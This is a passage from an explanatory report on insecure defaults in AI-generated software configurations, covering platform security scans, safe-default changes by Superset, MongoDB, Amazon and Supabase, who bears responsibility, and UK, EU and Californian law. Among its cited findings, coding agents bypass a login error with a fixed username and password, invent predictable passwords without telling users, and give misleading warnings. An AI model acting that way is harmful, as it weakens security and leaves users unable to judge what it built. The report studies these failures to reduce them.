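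Nothing similar checked the sites' own settings. One build signed its login tokens with a sample key, `dev-secret-change-me`, if the owner didn't supply one. Datadog Security Labs recommends that an application refuse to start when its key is missing. All six sites also let any logged-in user open other people's documents. The request hadn't prohibited this, and the agents that planned before building asked about frameworks but not about who should see the files.

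Some platforms now run their own checks. In June 2026, Lovable (2026) introduced a scan that runs automatically each time a user publishes and takes 10 to 15 seconds. It looks for missing row-level security, gaps in access rules and sensitive data exposed on the internet. The scan that Palmer criticised in 2025 checked only whether a rule existed. Finding faulty logic in the application's code still requires a separate scan, which takes two to four minutes and which users can skip.

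A scan protects people only if something happens when it finds a problem. On Lovable, administrators can block publication over critical findings, and users can have simple problems fixed automatically, but both options are off by default. Replit's feature for preparing security patches is also off by default, and it covers only flaws in outside software packages. If most people keep the settings they are given, these options will mainly help customers who already think about security. Lovable's announcement doesn't report how many faulty applications the scan has stopped.

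Platforms can also change who sees a project by default. Users on Lovable's free plan originally couldn't make a project private. The company gave them the choice in May 2025 and made every new project private by default in December, according to a statement reproduced in CommunityOne's *Lovable Clarifies Public Project Chat Visibility*. A private default doesn't secure the database behind a published website. The web shop has to be open to customers, so its orders would still depend on row-level security.

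### Software that refuses an unsafe setting

Makers of databases and other server software can design it to reject unsafe values, no matter who or what wrote them. The best evidence comes from Apache Superset, a program for making charts from company data. Superset signs its login cookies with a secret key, and for years every copy came with the same key, which the documentation told administrators to replace. *CVE-2023-27524* (Sunkavally, 2023), written for the security company Horizon3.ai, describes what happened when Superset's developers tried a gentler remedy and then a stricter one.

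Anyone who opens a Superset login page receives a signed cookie, so the company could test for known keys without logging in. In October 2021, 918 of the 1,288 servers it found (71%) used the original key. Three months later the developers changed the key to `CHANGE_ME_TO_A_COMPLEX_RANDOM_SECRET` and added a warning to the program's logs. In February 2023, 2,124 of 3,176 servers (67%) still used one of four publicly known keys, and many of them used the new placeholder.

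The placeholder was an instruction in capital letters, and most administrators evidently never saw it. If the warning had worked well, the share would have fallen much further, though the comparison is imperfect because the later count included two extra keys and many new servers. This suggests that the `changeme` comments and "replace before launch" notes that assistants add to their files may not work well either.

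In April 2023 Superset's developers released a version that won't start with the default key. Sunkavally gives no count from after this change. He noticed that the program still accepted `TEST_NON_DEV_SECRET`, a new sample key that came with Superset's ready-made Docker file. A list of forbidden values has to be updated whenever someone publishes a new sample key.

Oracle could protect the web shop in the same way by making its MySQL image reject `rootpassword` and the other sample values that models repeat. An agent might respond to the error by trying `rootpassword1`, so the error message should include an instruction to leave the line out and let the image generate the password.

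### MongoDB and Amazon storage

The closest thing to a large natural experiment is MongoDB's change in late 2017 to accept only local connections by default. The Next Web's *MongoDB 3.6 comes hardened against database ransomware by default* (2017) predicted that ransom attacks on MongoDB databases "won't be an issue any more".

Open MongoDB databases became much rarer but didn't disappear. Ayende's *Database security and defaults* quotes a 2017 count of 27,000 databases held to ransom and 99,000 still vulnerable. In January 2026, *MongoDB Ransom Isn’t Back* (Morag, 2026) reported 3,100 open without access restrictions, of which 1,416 had already lost their data to attackers. Taken at face value, these figures show a 97% drop in open databases, even though more than 200,000 MongoDB servers were visible on the internet.

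The new default does not explain the whole difference between the two counts, which used different methods. Many administrators also learned from the attacks to close their databases. MongoDB's packages for the main Linux systems had already accepted only local connections for several versions before 2017, according to MongoDB's *Network and Configuration Hardening*. Some of the victims must therefore have used older versions, installed the program another way or opened it to outside connections themselves.

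Other people's sample files also undo the safe default. Morag, of the security company Flare, found 763 container images on Docker Hub, a public library of ready-made containers, that start MongoDB with connections allowed from any address. Two had more than 15,000 downloads each. The setting has a legitimate purpose, because an application in another container can't reach a database that listens only inside its own. But if someone publishes the port without turning on passwords, the database is open to the internet. Assistants that learn from such files could easily repeat the setting.

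Since 2018, Amazon's S3 storage service has blocked public access by default for storage areas, or buckets, that people create through the website. In April 2023 Amazon extended this default to new buckets created by commands, programs and infrastructure files, as AWS's *Advanced Notice* (2022) explains. For more than four years, buckets created through the website therefore had a safer default than those created by scripts. This difference matters for generated configurations because assistants mostly write scripts and files.

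An agent can still make a bucket public, but it now has to turn the block off first, which leaves a line that a scanner or reviewer can catch. The announcements include no figures for exposed buckets before and after the change, so the effect is plausible but unmeasured.

### Supabase closes new tables

Supabase had the same gap between tables created on its website and tables created elsewhere. Its review of its 2025 security work describes several measures to narrow the gap, including a one-click option that turns on row-level security for tables created outside the control panel, and emails to owners about unprotected tables (Supabase, 2026). The one-click option helps only owners who know it exists, and the Superset figures suggest that warnings alone won't reach many people.

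Supabase (2026) announced a stronger change in April 2026. New tables had normally been reachable through the Data API, which web pages use to request records directly, but would now stay closed until someone explicitly granted access. This became the default for new projects on 30 May, with existing projects due to follow on 30 October. The change addresses the omission behind the Moltbook exposure, because a table now stays closed if an agent doesn't specify access.

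How well this works will depend on what agents do when the application fails to load its data. Repairs that weakened security had the highest recurrence rate in the experiment by Deng and colleagues, at 48.1%. In one example, an agent responded to a Supabase login error by adding a bypass with a fixed username and password. An agent could likewise respond to a closed table by granting everyone access without adding row-level security. Supabase's *Securing your API* tells developers to use both grants and row-level security for every exposed table.

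The large 2026 scans by UpGuard and Crissy Field can't show whether the change has helped, because they examined old and new projects together. Comparing projects created just before and just after 30 May would be more informative.

### What deployers can do themselves

People who use coding agents regularly can write a rules file, a text file in the project that the agent reads before it starts work. They can use it to require, for example, that databases never listen on public addresses and that passwords come from a random generator. The advantage over a careful prompt is that nobody has to remember to repeat the rules.

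Specific rules seem to work better than general requests for security. In Flood's tests, adding "write secure code" lowered the scores of seven of the nine models; only the two Claude models improved. Four of the five open models he ran locally scored lower on average with security prompts than without them. Secure Code Warrior, which sells security training for programmers, reports that carefully chosen rules cut the measured risk by 70% in the best case, while vague prompts were unreliable. Vargas and colleagues likewise found that Claude's files improved again when the request listed exact scanner rules.

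These results don't fully agree with the success of "ready for production". Flood used mostly older models writing isolated pieces of code, whereas Deng and colleagues used a newer agent working inside a real project. "Ready for production" may also lead an agent to do things that "secure" doesn't, such as finishing temporary code. Anyone who relies on a short instruction should test it on the model they use.

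A rules file can also make an agent's output less secure. Deng and colleagues found one that told the agent to protect an OpenAI key with a Caesar cipher, which shifts each character by a fixed amount, so that the key could go safely into public code. The agent followed the rule and exposed the key. A bad rule affects everything the agent builds in that project, and people copy rules files from one another as they do sample configurations.

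Scanners and human review can catch some of what the rules miss. A deployer can use a policy scanner to check each file automatically and reject any with open database ports or hardcoded passwords. Blocking only on a short list of serious faults makes sense at first, because people may learn to ignore a scanner that also flags missing storage notifications.

The owner of the web shop is unlikely to do any of this, but she could ask the assistant which parts of her shop a stranger can reach, then try to connect to port 3306 from her phone with the home Wi-Fi turned off. Testing from outside doesn't depend on the assistant's description being right. Deng and colleagues advise users to treat generated applications as prototypes and not casually expose them to real users. This is sensible, but she would have to give up the main thing she wanted.

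### Correcting a default for everyone at once

The best argument for acting on models and platforms is that one change reaches every later user. XiongMai would have needed to recover millions of cameras, and a bad forum answer stays in every project that copied it. If an AI company stops its model from writing `rootpassword`, later users get a better file without learning anything about databases. The similarity between answers helps attackers, but it would also let one fix protect many users.

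But a new default changes what people build next, and the old systems stay as they are. Suppose that an assistant's users have set up 10,000 databases a month with the same weak password for two years, and that 5% of the surviving databases go offline each month. The number still running is

10,000 × (1 − 0.95²⁴) ÷ 0.05 ≈ 141,600

If the company then fixes the model completely, the number a year later is

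141,600 × 0.95¹² ≈ 76,500

Without the fix, the number of exposed databases would have grown to about 168,400. The fix more than halves the number within a year but still leaves 76,500 for an attacker to find. These figures are invented, and the decline will be slower if abandoned databases stay online longer.

Amazon's change did not apply to existing buckets, and AWS's *ACCT.08* still advises customers to turn on the block themselves for any created before 28 April 2023. Hosting companies can sometimes secure existing systems too, because they run them. In January 2026 Supabase announced that it would switch off GraphQL, an optional way of querying a database, in existing projects that were more than 30 days old and had never used it. Supabase's *Breaking Change* (2026) exempted projects with any recorded requests, so the company could turn off the unused feature without breaking working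 applications.

Closing tables that are already in use is harder, because a stranger reading the orders table can look much the same to the company as a customer's browser loading it for a legitimate reason. Supabase's plan for October applied to new tables in existing projects, so tables that were already open would presumably stay open. Software makers face a similar problem with upgrades. Superset's refusal to start also affects an old server when its administrator installs the new version, but some administrators will put off an upgrade that stops their server from working.

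AI companies have less reach than either. They can update a model that runs on their own computers, but they can't edit a file that a user saved last year or replace an open-weight model, which people download and run themselves. The developer may publish a safer version, but old copies will keep producing the same settings for as long as anyone uses them. Flood's tests in 2026 still included CodeLlama, which dates from 2023. Products that reject bad settings are more useful here, since a database can refuse `rootpassword` whichever model wrote it.

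Even on a company's own computers, updating a model only makes an old setting less likely to appear, whereas a manufacturer can replace a factory password outright. Deng and colleagues ran each combination of flaw and condition three times, and in 22% of the combinations the flaw returned in some runs but not others. A company would need to test a corrected model many times, with differently worded requests, to know how often the old setting still appears.

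Central control also spreads mistakes. In February 2026, while reorganising its permissions system, Lovable accidentally restored access to chats in public projects that it had previously made unreadable. Researchers reported the problem through the company's disclosure programme, but the contractors handling the reports closed them because they thought the access was intended. Lovable reversed the change as soon as it understood what had happened, according to the statement quoted by Enterprise Security Tech. Users had not changed any settings, so anyone who had checked their project before the change would have had no reason to check it again.

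An attacker who gains control of a central channel can do more damage than an accident. Attackers who hijacked a Totolink update server, for example, used it to help build the Aisuru botnet. Companies can limit the risks from both attacks and accidents by releasing a changed default to a small share of users first and testing from outside whether closed data has stayed closed. Supabase planned to introduce its new table setting over several weeks for similar reasons. A gradual release leaves some users with the old default for longer, but this is reasonable when the alternative is to expose everyone at once.

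## Who should answer for an unsafe generated default

Suppose an attacker guesses `rootpassword` and copies the web shop's orders, including the names and addresses of 300 customers. The shop's owner could have changed the password before she ran the file. The AI company could have trained its model not to write that password, and Oracle could have made its MySQL image reject it. If she had built the shop on an app-building platform, the platform's operator could have refused to publish it. Which of them is responsible depends partly on what "responsible" means.

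### Four senses of responsibility

Responsibility can mean having caused something. A model wrote the password into the file, and the owner put it on a live server by running the file. People who wrote old tutorials may have contributed too, if the model learned the password from them. Hardly anyone would blame them for this theft, so helping to cause a setting isn't enough for blame.

Blame usually also requires that the harm was foreseeable. The owner could foresee it only if she understood that strangers could reach her database. An AI company can't know which of its users will lose data, but it can predict that some will if its model keeps writing weak passwords. Trail of Bits described the problem publicly in 2024, so AI companies now have little excuse for not foreseeing it.

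The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed a test that sets fault aside. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), he argued for placing the cost of an accident on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. Say that 100,000 people receive the same weak password, and that each would need half an hour to learn why it is dangerous and replace it. Say also that the AI company would need 5,000 hours of work to correct its model, and that the correction would protect 80% of those users. The company's cost for each protected user is

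5,000 ÷ 80,000 = 0.0625 hours

or just under four minutes, so the company is the cheaper avoider. If only 1,000 people received the password, its cost would be more than six hours per protected user, and the users could prevent the harm more cheaply themselves. The figures are invented, but they show that the more an assistant's answers repeat, the stronger the case for making the AI company fix them.

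When it is unclear who could prevent a harm at the lowest cost, Calabresi suggested holding responsible the party that can most easily pay or persuade the others to act. For an AI-built application, that party is probably the platform, which already deals with the customer, the AI company and the database host.

Finally, a party can be responsible because it has taken on a role. A lifeguard who ignores a drowning swimmer neglects a duty that the other bathers don't have, even if they swim just as well. The shop's owner took on a duty to her customers when she asked for their addresses. A company that offers finished applications to people who can't program arguably takes on part of the job of the engineer those people would otherwise have hired.

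### The deployer

AI companies usually assign responsibility to the deployer, the person or organisation that puts a system into use. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), users must evaluate output before using it, with human review where appropriate, and they use it at their "sole risk". Where the law allows, OpenAI limits its liability to $100 or what the user paid for the service in the last 12 months, whichever is greater. An older version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* made customers "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs". ConductAtlas, a site that tracks terms of service, lists a similar clause for 282 of 352 platforms in its record *User Must Not Solely Rely on Output Accuracy*.

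A good argument for these terms is that only the deployer knows whether a database will hold practice data or patients' records, and whether it will run on a laptop or a public server. GitGuardian similarly writes about leaked secrets that developers "remain in control of what gets accepted, edited, ignored, or pushed". Brenda Leong, a lawyer who directs an AI practice, said in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* that people bear some responsibility for understanding that the machine is "not your mother, your mechanic", or their lawyer. She was discussing legal advice, but her point applies equally to a database file.

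However, a developer who agrees to a general warning still doesn't know which line is dangerous. Irregular found that coding agents may make up a password without the developer's knowledge. Even when an agent asks, it may ask about the wrong thing. In one of Irregular's tests, GPT-5.2-Codex reasoned that it would confirm its plan with the user, but it asked only about the password's length and characters, not how to generate it, so the user would have unknowingly approved a predictable password.

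Defenders of the terms can reply that a deployer doesn't need to understand every line to know that nobody has checked the system. The web shop's owner could have used an established shop service, or paid someone for an hour's review, before collecting customers' addresses. That is fair to ask of a business, and more so of a professional. The argument is less convincing when the company that wrote the warning also advertises its product to people who can't judge the result.

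### The AI developer

Irregular wants AI companies to train their models and direct their agents to prefer secure password generation "out of the box". It also advises software teams to put rules about passwords in their project files, but considers such rules secondary to technical controls that prevent or override passwords the agent invents.

The best argument for this position is that a single user can't see the problem. `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w` looks like an excellent password, but it appeared 18 times in a collection of 50 answers. OpenAI prohibits ChatGPT users from extracting output automatically, so an ordinary user couldn't repeat the experiment there with a script. The company does warn, including in its *Europe Terms of Use*, that "other users may receive similar output". The clause is about who owns the output, but it shows that the company knows its answers can repeat.

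Companies other than the AI developer can find the pattern, as Irregular and GitGuardian both did, but they can't retrain a proprietary model or see how often real users receive a given password. OpenAI may be able to check how often this happens, since its terms allow it to use people's conversations to keep its services safe.

One objection is that the model only repeats practices it learned from the software industry. GitGuardian found 24,008 secrets in public configuration files for MCP, a standard for connecting AI models to other software, and 2,117 of them were valid. Popular MCP setup guides often recommend putting keys directly into these files. A model that learns from such a guide will do the same, and so will a person who follows it. Another objection is that a general-purpose model can't distinguish a school exercise, where `rootpassword` does no harm, from a hospital's database.

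Neither objection excuses the AI developer from trying. A company that sells advice is expected to correct bad sources, especially after researchers have pointed them out. Not knowing how someone will use a file is also a reason to choose the safer value, since a random password is almost no trouble for the student. Trail of Bits suggests that users should still be able to get insecure code, but it should "definitely not be the default". The argument is a little weaker for ports, because an application may stop working if the model closes a port the application needs.

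### The platform

Dor Zvi, whose company Red Access found thousands of exposed applications, told Axios that it isn't "feasible to educate the whole world around security". He said that his mother builds software with Lovable and that he doesn't expect her to think about "role-based access", which gives different users different permissions.

If users can't learn to protect themselves, the platform's operator is an obvious candidate for responsibility. It writes the instructions that accompany each request, hosts the resulting application and controls publication. Unlike the AI developer, it can inspect the finished application. The case for holding it responsible is also stronger than for any other company involved, because it invites people who can't program to publish software.

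Platform companies answer that many customers want their applications to be public. Blake Brodie, a spokesperson for Base44, told Axios that a publicly accessible application isn't evidence of a security flaw, "any more than a public webpage being visible online constitutes a breach". These companies can't always tell which records an owner meant to publish, and they may have to read private data to find out.

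That is a good reason to offer the public option, but not to preselect it. A platform can show the owner what a stranger would see and ask her to confirm before it publishes anything. She then makes a real choice, and the company has better grounds for holding her responsible for it. If she sees her customers' records on that screen and still publishes them, the company has done most of what anyone could reasonably expect.

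### The maker of the database or cloud service

Trail of Bits argues that cloud providers should assume people are already pasting in configurations from ChatGPT and Claude, and should block common passwords and other bad patterns. It compares this to the existing protection against saving secret keys to GitHub. It believes the people who least understand weak passwords are also the most likely to paste one in unchanged. A database that won't start with `rootpassword` protects them whether the password came from a model, a tutorial or a colleague.

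Oracle could object that the assistant's file overrode the safe default in Oracle's image, so holding Oracle responsible seems odd. Refusing common passwords would also break many harmless test systems. Volunteers who give away their database software could add that they never agreed to look after strangers' servers.

The duty can be narrow enough to meet most of these objections. A maker could reject only the best-known sample values and let people who want one for testing switch the check off. The maker wouldn't be responsible for every weak password, and couldn't be, because a database can't detect that a model made up `Rt7xK9mP2vNqL4wB`. Only the AI developer can deal with such passwords at the source. Trail of Bits doesn't rely on cloud providers alone. In the same post, it tells users not to trust AI output blindly and asks AI companies to make insecure code harder to get.

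### CISA's "secure by design" principle

The best-known official position is that responsibility should move from customers to manufacturers. CISA and nine other agencies published guidance taking this position in April 2023, shortly after a US national strategy, which CISA quoted, had concluded that end users "bear too great a burden" for cyber risks. In October, CISA and 17 partners, including agencies from Britain, Germany and Japan, issued a longer edition. CISA's *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* places responsibility "upstream, with the manufacturers", because that is where it is most likely to prevent break-ins. This reasoning is close to Calabresi's, since it assigns responsibility based on who can reduce the risk, not who was at fault.

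The guidance also applies to makers of AI models, although CISA accepts that some practices may need adapting. CISA devotes much of it to arguing against hardening guides, instructions for making a product safer after installation. It objects that these guides can be hard to find, often require expert knowledge and leave millions of customers to repeat the same work. A clause telling users to evaluate an assistant's output has the same weakness and includes no instructions for doing so.

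When a breach affects a customer who hadn't turned on a security feature, CISA also wants the manufacturer to explain whether the feature would have prevented the breach and consider turning it on for everyone at no charge, instead of pointing out that the customer had left it off. Customers keep some responsibility, because the guidance only rules out placing the burden "solely" on them.

The principle doesn't settle which manufacturer should act. Zabierek and Lord (2026) write in *Introducing the Software Safety Institute* that responsibility should rest with "those best positioned to prevent harm", by which they mean software makers. A camera has one obvious maker, but the web shop involves an AI developer, a database maker and perhaps a platform, all of which make software. CISA and the FBI addressed later guidance to providers of cloud services and software as a service as well, so hosting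 an application doesn't exempt a company from the principle.

Technology companies complained that CISA was effectively trying to regulate software through the campaign, and they resisted the firmer commitments it first wanted in a public pledge, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In March 2025 the trade group BSA asked the White House to end "quasi-regulatory actions in cybersecurity", though it didn't name the campaign. OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, notes that some of the guidance fits finished products but not components. CISA concedes that development costs may rise and that small manufacturers may struggle.

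The opposite complaint is that the campaign asks for too little. CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* is "voluntary and not legally binding". Cybersecurity Dive reported more than 250 signatories in 2025, and Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* counts 367 in 2026. But signatures are a poor measure of whether products are safer. Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) concludes that years of voluntary pledges have underdelivered, and that companies resist "owning" their customers' security because the phrase suggests legal liability.

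CISA still promotes the principle, most recently in a review published in August 2026, but it has less power to press companies. Lauren Zabierek and Bob Lord, who led the campaign, left the agency in 2025 and launched their own nonprofit in November 2026. *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026) describes an agency still recovering from major workforce cuts. A week later, Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that the White House had also left CISA out of its new AI task force.

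### Four test cases

The table applies the four senses to four situations. In it, "AI developer" includes the company that builds the coding agent, which is often also the company that develops the model.

| Case | Caused the setting | Could foresee the harm | Could prevent it most cheaply | Had taken on a role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner leaves a marked placeholder in place | AI developer and owner | AI developer and owner | AI developer or database maker | Owner, towards her customers |
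| Agent deploys unattended for a novice | AI developer and platform | AI developer and platform | Platform | Platform, and owner towards her customers |
| Professional overrides a warning | Professional | Professional | Professional | Professional and employer |
| Someone runs an open-weight model privately | AI developer and user | AI developer, if it tested the model | User, or database maker for well-known values | User |

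Placeholders often come with advice to replace them. One agent in Irregular's tests wrote a database password with the comment "IMPORTANT: rotate this before using in production", where "rotate" means "replace". An owner who read that and ignored it deserves much of the blame, because the warning was specific and arrived in time. But Trail of Bits asked how many people would act on a similar reminder from Claude, and the experience with Superset's placeholder key suggests that many won't. An AI company that knows this can foresee the harm as well as the owner can, and its model could have left the value blank.

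The novice has a much better excuse. Suppose an agent on an app-building platform creates the shop overnight and leaves the orders table open. The owner has received no warning and has never seen the setting, so GitGuardian's description of developers in control doesn't fit her. The platform's operator could have caught the open table with an automatic check. The owner still owes something to her customers, who had no say in how she built the shop. She knew that she was collecting their addresses and that she couldn't check the system herself. It is reasonable to expect her to close the shop and tell them as soon as she learns of the leak, even if the platform deserves most of the blame.

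All four tests give nearly the same answer for the professional. If an agent restricts a database to local connections and an engineer orders it to open the port anyway, the choice is the engineer's. The engineer's employer may share the blame if it set an impossible deadline. GitGuardian describes leaks as the work of "people under time pressure making local decisions in complex systems".

The answer changes if the warning was bad. In Irregular's tests, Gemini 3 Pro advised against using a password it had written, but on the grounds that the password had been "processed through servers". An engineer who accepted that risk would not have learned about the real one, which was that the password was predictable. Too many warnings can be as bad as a misleading one. CISA wants software to repeat its alerts while a system is unsafe, but acknowledges the danger of alert fatigue.

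An open-weight model moves responsibility towards the user. Suppose someone downloads Llama 3.3 70B, runs it at home and uses a password it generated on a public server. Meta, the developer, can't see the conversation or correct the downloaded copy, and no platform is involved. Meta could still have tested the model before releasing it, since GitGuardian needed a sample of only 200 passwords to find the pattern. Under OpenSSF's distinction between products and components, a bare model is closer to a component. A company that builds an agent around it and sells the result takes on the manufacturer's role. Someone who builds an agent only for herself is both manufacturer and customer, and can fairly be expected to use a proper password generator.

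### Shared responsibility and the risk that nobody acts

In most of these cases more than one party is responsible, and CISA's August review likewise calls software security "a shared responsibility", as Help Net Security reports. One party's blame doesn't reduce another's. If two nurses both fail to check the same dose, neither is less careless because the other failed too. Compensation does have to be divided, because the victims' losses are a fixed sum.

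The practical danger is that each party leaves the work to the others. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called a related difficulty the "problem of many hands" in 1980, writing about government decisions to which so many officials contribute that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. Suppose that an AI developer, a platform, a database maker and a deployer each catch half of all unsafe settings, independently of one another. The share that gets past all four is

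0.5⁴ ≈ 6%

If each relies on the other three and catches only a tenth, the share is

0.9⁴ ≈ 66%

Leaked credentials show how long a known type of problem can persist when several parties could fix it. In January 2026 GitGuardian retested credentials it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked. The owners could have replaced them, and the issuing services could probably have cancelled many of them. Some owners may not have known that their credentials had leaked, so the figure doesn't prove that anyone was waiting for someone else to act.

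Giving each party a specific duty would reduce this risk. A reasonable division follows from who controls a setting and who has the information to judge it:

- The AI developer answers for the values its model makes up, including passwords and keys, and for the ports it opens without a request.
- The platform answers for the publishing setting and for basic access rules in the applications it hosts.
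- The database maker or cloud provider answers for accepting sample values that are already widely known.
- The deployer answers for deciding who should have access, for any safe setting she overrides, and for acting when someone reports a problem.

In the case of the web shop's stolen orders, this division puts most of the blame for the password on the AI developer and some on Oracle for accepting it. The owner would answer mainly for what she does once she learns of the theft. A professional administrator in her place would also have to explain why they ran the file without reading it.

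## What the law requires of those who set defaults

California, the United Kingdom and the European Union have all passed laws against insecure factory settings in the ten years since Mirai. These laws bind companies that make or sell products, so whether they cover a password that an AI assistant wrote depends on what counts as a product and who counts as its manufacturer. The legal texts settle part of this question. The rest is opinion, because the most relevant EU duties don't apply yet and courts haven't been able to interpret them.

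### California's law on connected devices

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 327* (2018), in force since January 2020, requires manufacturers to equip connected devices with "reasonable" security features that suit what each device does and the information it handles. If people can log in to a device from outside the local network, the manufacturer can meet this standard by giving every device a different preset password or by making users create their own login before they first get access. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, an amendment added a third option, a labelling scheme that follows NIST criteria.

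A manufacturer that gives each device a unique password might still fail to comply with California's law if the passwords are obvious, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter in *California Governor Signs into Law Bill Requiring Internet-Connected Devices to Have Reasonable Security Features* (2018). The law's text supports this reading because both password options remain subject to the general test of reasonableness.

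The law covers only physical objects. It doesn't make manufacturers responsible for unaffiliated software that a user adds, or require app stores to check what they offer. If the owner of the web shop runs MySQL on her laptop, the laptop's maker isn't responsible for `rootpassword` under this law. The AI company isn't either, because it didn't make the laptop.

Only public lawyers, such as the state's attorney general, can enforce the law, so the owner of a hacked camera can't use it to sue. The law also doesn't specify any penalties (Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, *California Passes New Connected Device Cybersecurity Law*). A company that only buys finished devices and puts its brand on them doesn't count as a manufacturer. That exception could have excused many of the brands that sold XiongMai's cameras.

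### The British password rule

The UK's *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022* treats anyone who markets a product under their own name as a manufacturer, even if another company made it. It also places duties on importers and retailers. When a product has several manufacturers, each of them must comply. A brand that sold a XiongMai recorder in the UK today would therefore share responsibility for its password with XiongMai.

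The exact rule is in the UK Government's *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products) Regulations* (2023), in force since 29 April 2024. Every password must be unique to the individual product or chosen by its user. A unique password must not:

- come from a counter, as `password1` and `password2` do;
- come from publicly available information;
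- come from a serial number or similar identifier, unless the manufacturer uses an accepted form of encryption or keyed hashing;
- be guessable in some other way that good industry practice wouldn't accept.

The regulations define good practice as the skill and care of an experienced cryptographer. The rule doesn't apply while a product is in its factory default state, so a camera can apparently ship with a shared password if the set-up process replaces it.

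Manufacturers can also comply by following the password provisions of ETSI EN 303 645, a voluntary European standard for consumer devices. The standard grew out of a 2018 British code of practice and has contained 13 baseline requirements since its June 2020 edition. Amendments to the regulations have since allowed manufacturers to comply through certain Japanese or Singaporean security labels instead. Another change, in February 2025, exempted cars and several other kinds of vehicle, according to the UK Government's *Regulations: consumer connectable product security*.

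The UK Parliament set the maximum penalty for a breach at £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, plus up to £20,000 for each day the breach continues after the payment deadline.

The regulator, the Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), has so far relied mainly on advice and correction. In the year to March 2026 it completed over 100 product assessments and checked more than 200 companies' policies for receiving reports of security flaws. OPSS's *Delivery Report 2025/26* describes it as still "building evidence for future enforcement". OPSS's published list of formal actions for October 2025 to March 2026 includes notices about products such as toys and a network cable that didn't meet its fire rating, but none under the rules for connectable products.

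It isn't known whether the rule has made passwords safer. In *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024), a survey for Britain's technology department (DSIT), 17 of 33 manufacturers said before the rule took effect that all their products already met it. The researchers had identified 394 manufacturers, and some of those that declined to take part were worried about revealing that they didn't comply. A separate check of public information on 70 companies found that 32 met the password rule at least partly.

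In another check, the testing company SafeShark found that 92 of 124 products failed the British requirements, according to Vigilance Security Magazine's *SafeShark exposes alarming non compliance rates in connected consumer devices*. But the failures it detailed were missing information about how to report flaws and how long security updates would last, so those products may all have had good passwords. To measure the rule's effect, researchers would have to test the passwords of similar products made before and after April 2024.

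The manufacturers that DSIT consulted generally found the requirements easy to implement, apart from the one on update periods. This fits the argument that manufacturers can prevent the harm more cheaply than their customers can.

### The EU's secure default duty

From 11 December 2027, the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) will require manufacturers of hardware and software to supply products "with a secure by default configuration". The quotation is from the Act's first annex, as reproduced by cyberresilienceact.eu, an unofficial guide. Manufacturers can agree on a different configuration only with a business customer and only for a tailor-made product. Each manufacturer has to assess the risks of its own product and choose settings accordingly; the annex does not list forbidden passwords or ports.

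Since 11 September 2026, the EU Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report severe security incidents and any flaw in their products that attackers are exploiting. The first notice is due within 24 hours, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), and the duty extends to products that were already on sale. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. From December 2027, the Act will also let consumer organisations bring cases on behalf of the people affected, which California's law does not.

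A camera maker that ships its cameras with settings chosen by an AI model has the same duties as if an engineer had chosen them. The table shows how the three laws would probably treat some settings that models have produced.

| Setting in the camera | California | UK password rule | EU, from December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `rootpassword` in every copy | Fails the unique-password option | Prohibited | Almost certainly fails |
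| `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w` in a third of copies | Fails the unique-password option | Prohibited | Almost certainly fails |
| A different but predictable password in each copy | May fail the general test, in Arnold & Porter's opinion | Prohibited if good practice wouldn't accept it | Probably fails |
| `supersecretkey` as a signing key | Only the general test applies | Not covered, because cryptographic keys don't count as passwords | Probably fails |
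| A database port open to every address | Only the general test applies | Not covered | Depends on the product and its risks |

The British entries for the first two rows follow directly from the text, assuming that the passwords stay in force after set-up. Most of the other entries are interpretation. The British rule precisely addresses the default passwords that made Mirai possible, but it does not cover the signing keys that Invicti found in many generated applications. The EU's duty is vaguer but covers much more.

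The Act may also affect the software that a generated file configures. Docker describes its handling of published ports as "insecure by default", which will be hard to reconcile with the Act's wording on defaults after December 2027 if regulators treat Docker's software as a commercial product. Oracle's MySQL image is in a better position because its own default is safe. Nothing in that wording clearly requires Oracle to reject `rootpassword` when an assistant's file overrides the default.

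### Installed software and remote software

The Act distinguishes software that people install from software that they only use over the internet. A program counts as a product only if a company supplies it to users who run it on their own systems. Software that runs remotely "regularly falls outside the scope", according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), which summarises the European Commission's July 2026 guidance. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act European Commission finalises guidance* makes the same distinction between an app someone downloads and a service they only access. The guidance isn't binding, but Jones Day expects the authorities that enforce the Act to refer to it so that they interpret the Act consistently.

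As an exception, a remote service counts as part of an installed product if the product can't perform one of its functions without the service and the manufacturer developed it or is responsible for it. The cloud feature that exposed XiongMai's cameras would probably have qualified.

A browser-based app-building platform mostly counts as a remote service, and so does a database hosting company. The European Union regulates cloud providers through a separate directive on network security, which applies to medium-sized and larger companies. That directive mainly covers how a provider manages its own security risks and doesn't regulate the settings that customers receive. The moral case for holding the platform responsible when a novice publishes an unsafe application is strong, but the EU's secure default duty may not apply to the platform.

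### Compensation for defective software

A second EU law, the new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), generally requires manufacturers to compensate people for damage that an unsafe product causes, even if the manufacturer wasn't careless. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law by the same date, and residents of any state that is late will have to rely on older rules in the meantime.

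The directive treats software as a product whether people install it or use it through the cloud, so it reaches some services that the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't. However, its preamble excludes information, including the "mere source code" of software.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for certain kinds of harm, including death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. Harm to property or data for professional use does not count. If an intruder erased someone's family photographs through an open database, the owner could claim for the resulting financial loss. The directive would seldom help if the intruder only copied a list of names and addresses, because nothing would have been destroyed.

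### A novice who sells a generated application

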